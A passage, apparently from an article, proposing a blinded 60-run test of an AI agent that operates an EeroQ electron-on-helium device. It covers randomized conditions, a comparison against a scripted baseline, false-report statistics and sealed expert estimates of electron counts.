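| Empty sensor with crosstalk | Leave the Doors closed and mis-set the cancelling wave | No electrons, and a signal caused by crosstalk |

The test would run as follows:

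1. The companies publish the prompt, the scoring rules and the time limit in advance. They count every message to the agent after the start as an intervention, as the HERA team did.
2. A physicist from outside both companies draws up the order of the 60 runs and publishes a hash of the list. The person operating the agent does not see the list.
3. Each run begins with a fresh session, the same prompt and the same notes. The agent has no access to the preparation records or to earlier runs.
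4. The agent reports its conclusion, its evidence and the cause of any fault. "Cannot tell" is an acceptable answer if the agent gives a good reason, as it was in the HERA trial.
5. A plain script faces the same 60 conditions. An experienced EeroQ engineer writes it, with the same information about likely faults as the agent's developers.
6. The companies publish every session, including failed and interrupted ones.

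An agent that always reported electrons would be right in 36 of the 60 runs, so the companies should give the results for the 24 empty runs separately. Even if an agent made no false reports in those 24, its true false-report rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The scores should also separate noticing a fault, identifying its cause and recovering from it, since the microscope agents often managed only the first.

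The time required looks manageable. Under the earlier assumptions, a 100-point sweep of a 45-electron packet needs about seven seconds of averaging. If loading, sweeping and analysis took half an hour per run, the agent and the script together would need 60 hours.

The saved plots would make further tests easier to run. The companies could give them to the agent with and without Ising and compare the conclusions, which would show what Nvidia's model contributes, something not yet shown. They could also give other models the record of a run, ending just before a difficult decision, and ask them what to do next, as in the HERA replays.

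A script may do well on these faults because its author knows what to look for. To test troubleshooting as well, the outside physicist should add a few runs with a fault, such as two swapped control lines, that neither the script's author nor the agent's developers know about. An experienced engineer should confirm beforehand that the available measurements are enough to find it.

The companies could also ask a question that staff can't settle just by choosing how to load the chip, such as how many electrons a packet contains. Castoria and colleagues estimated 37 electrons by comparing a measured map with simulations. An EeroQ expert could make a similar estimate for a new packet and keep it sealed while the agent planned its own map, ran the simulations and stated its uncertainty. If the two numbers differed, the outside physicist would need to examine both analyses, because the expert's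 could be wrong.
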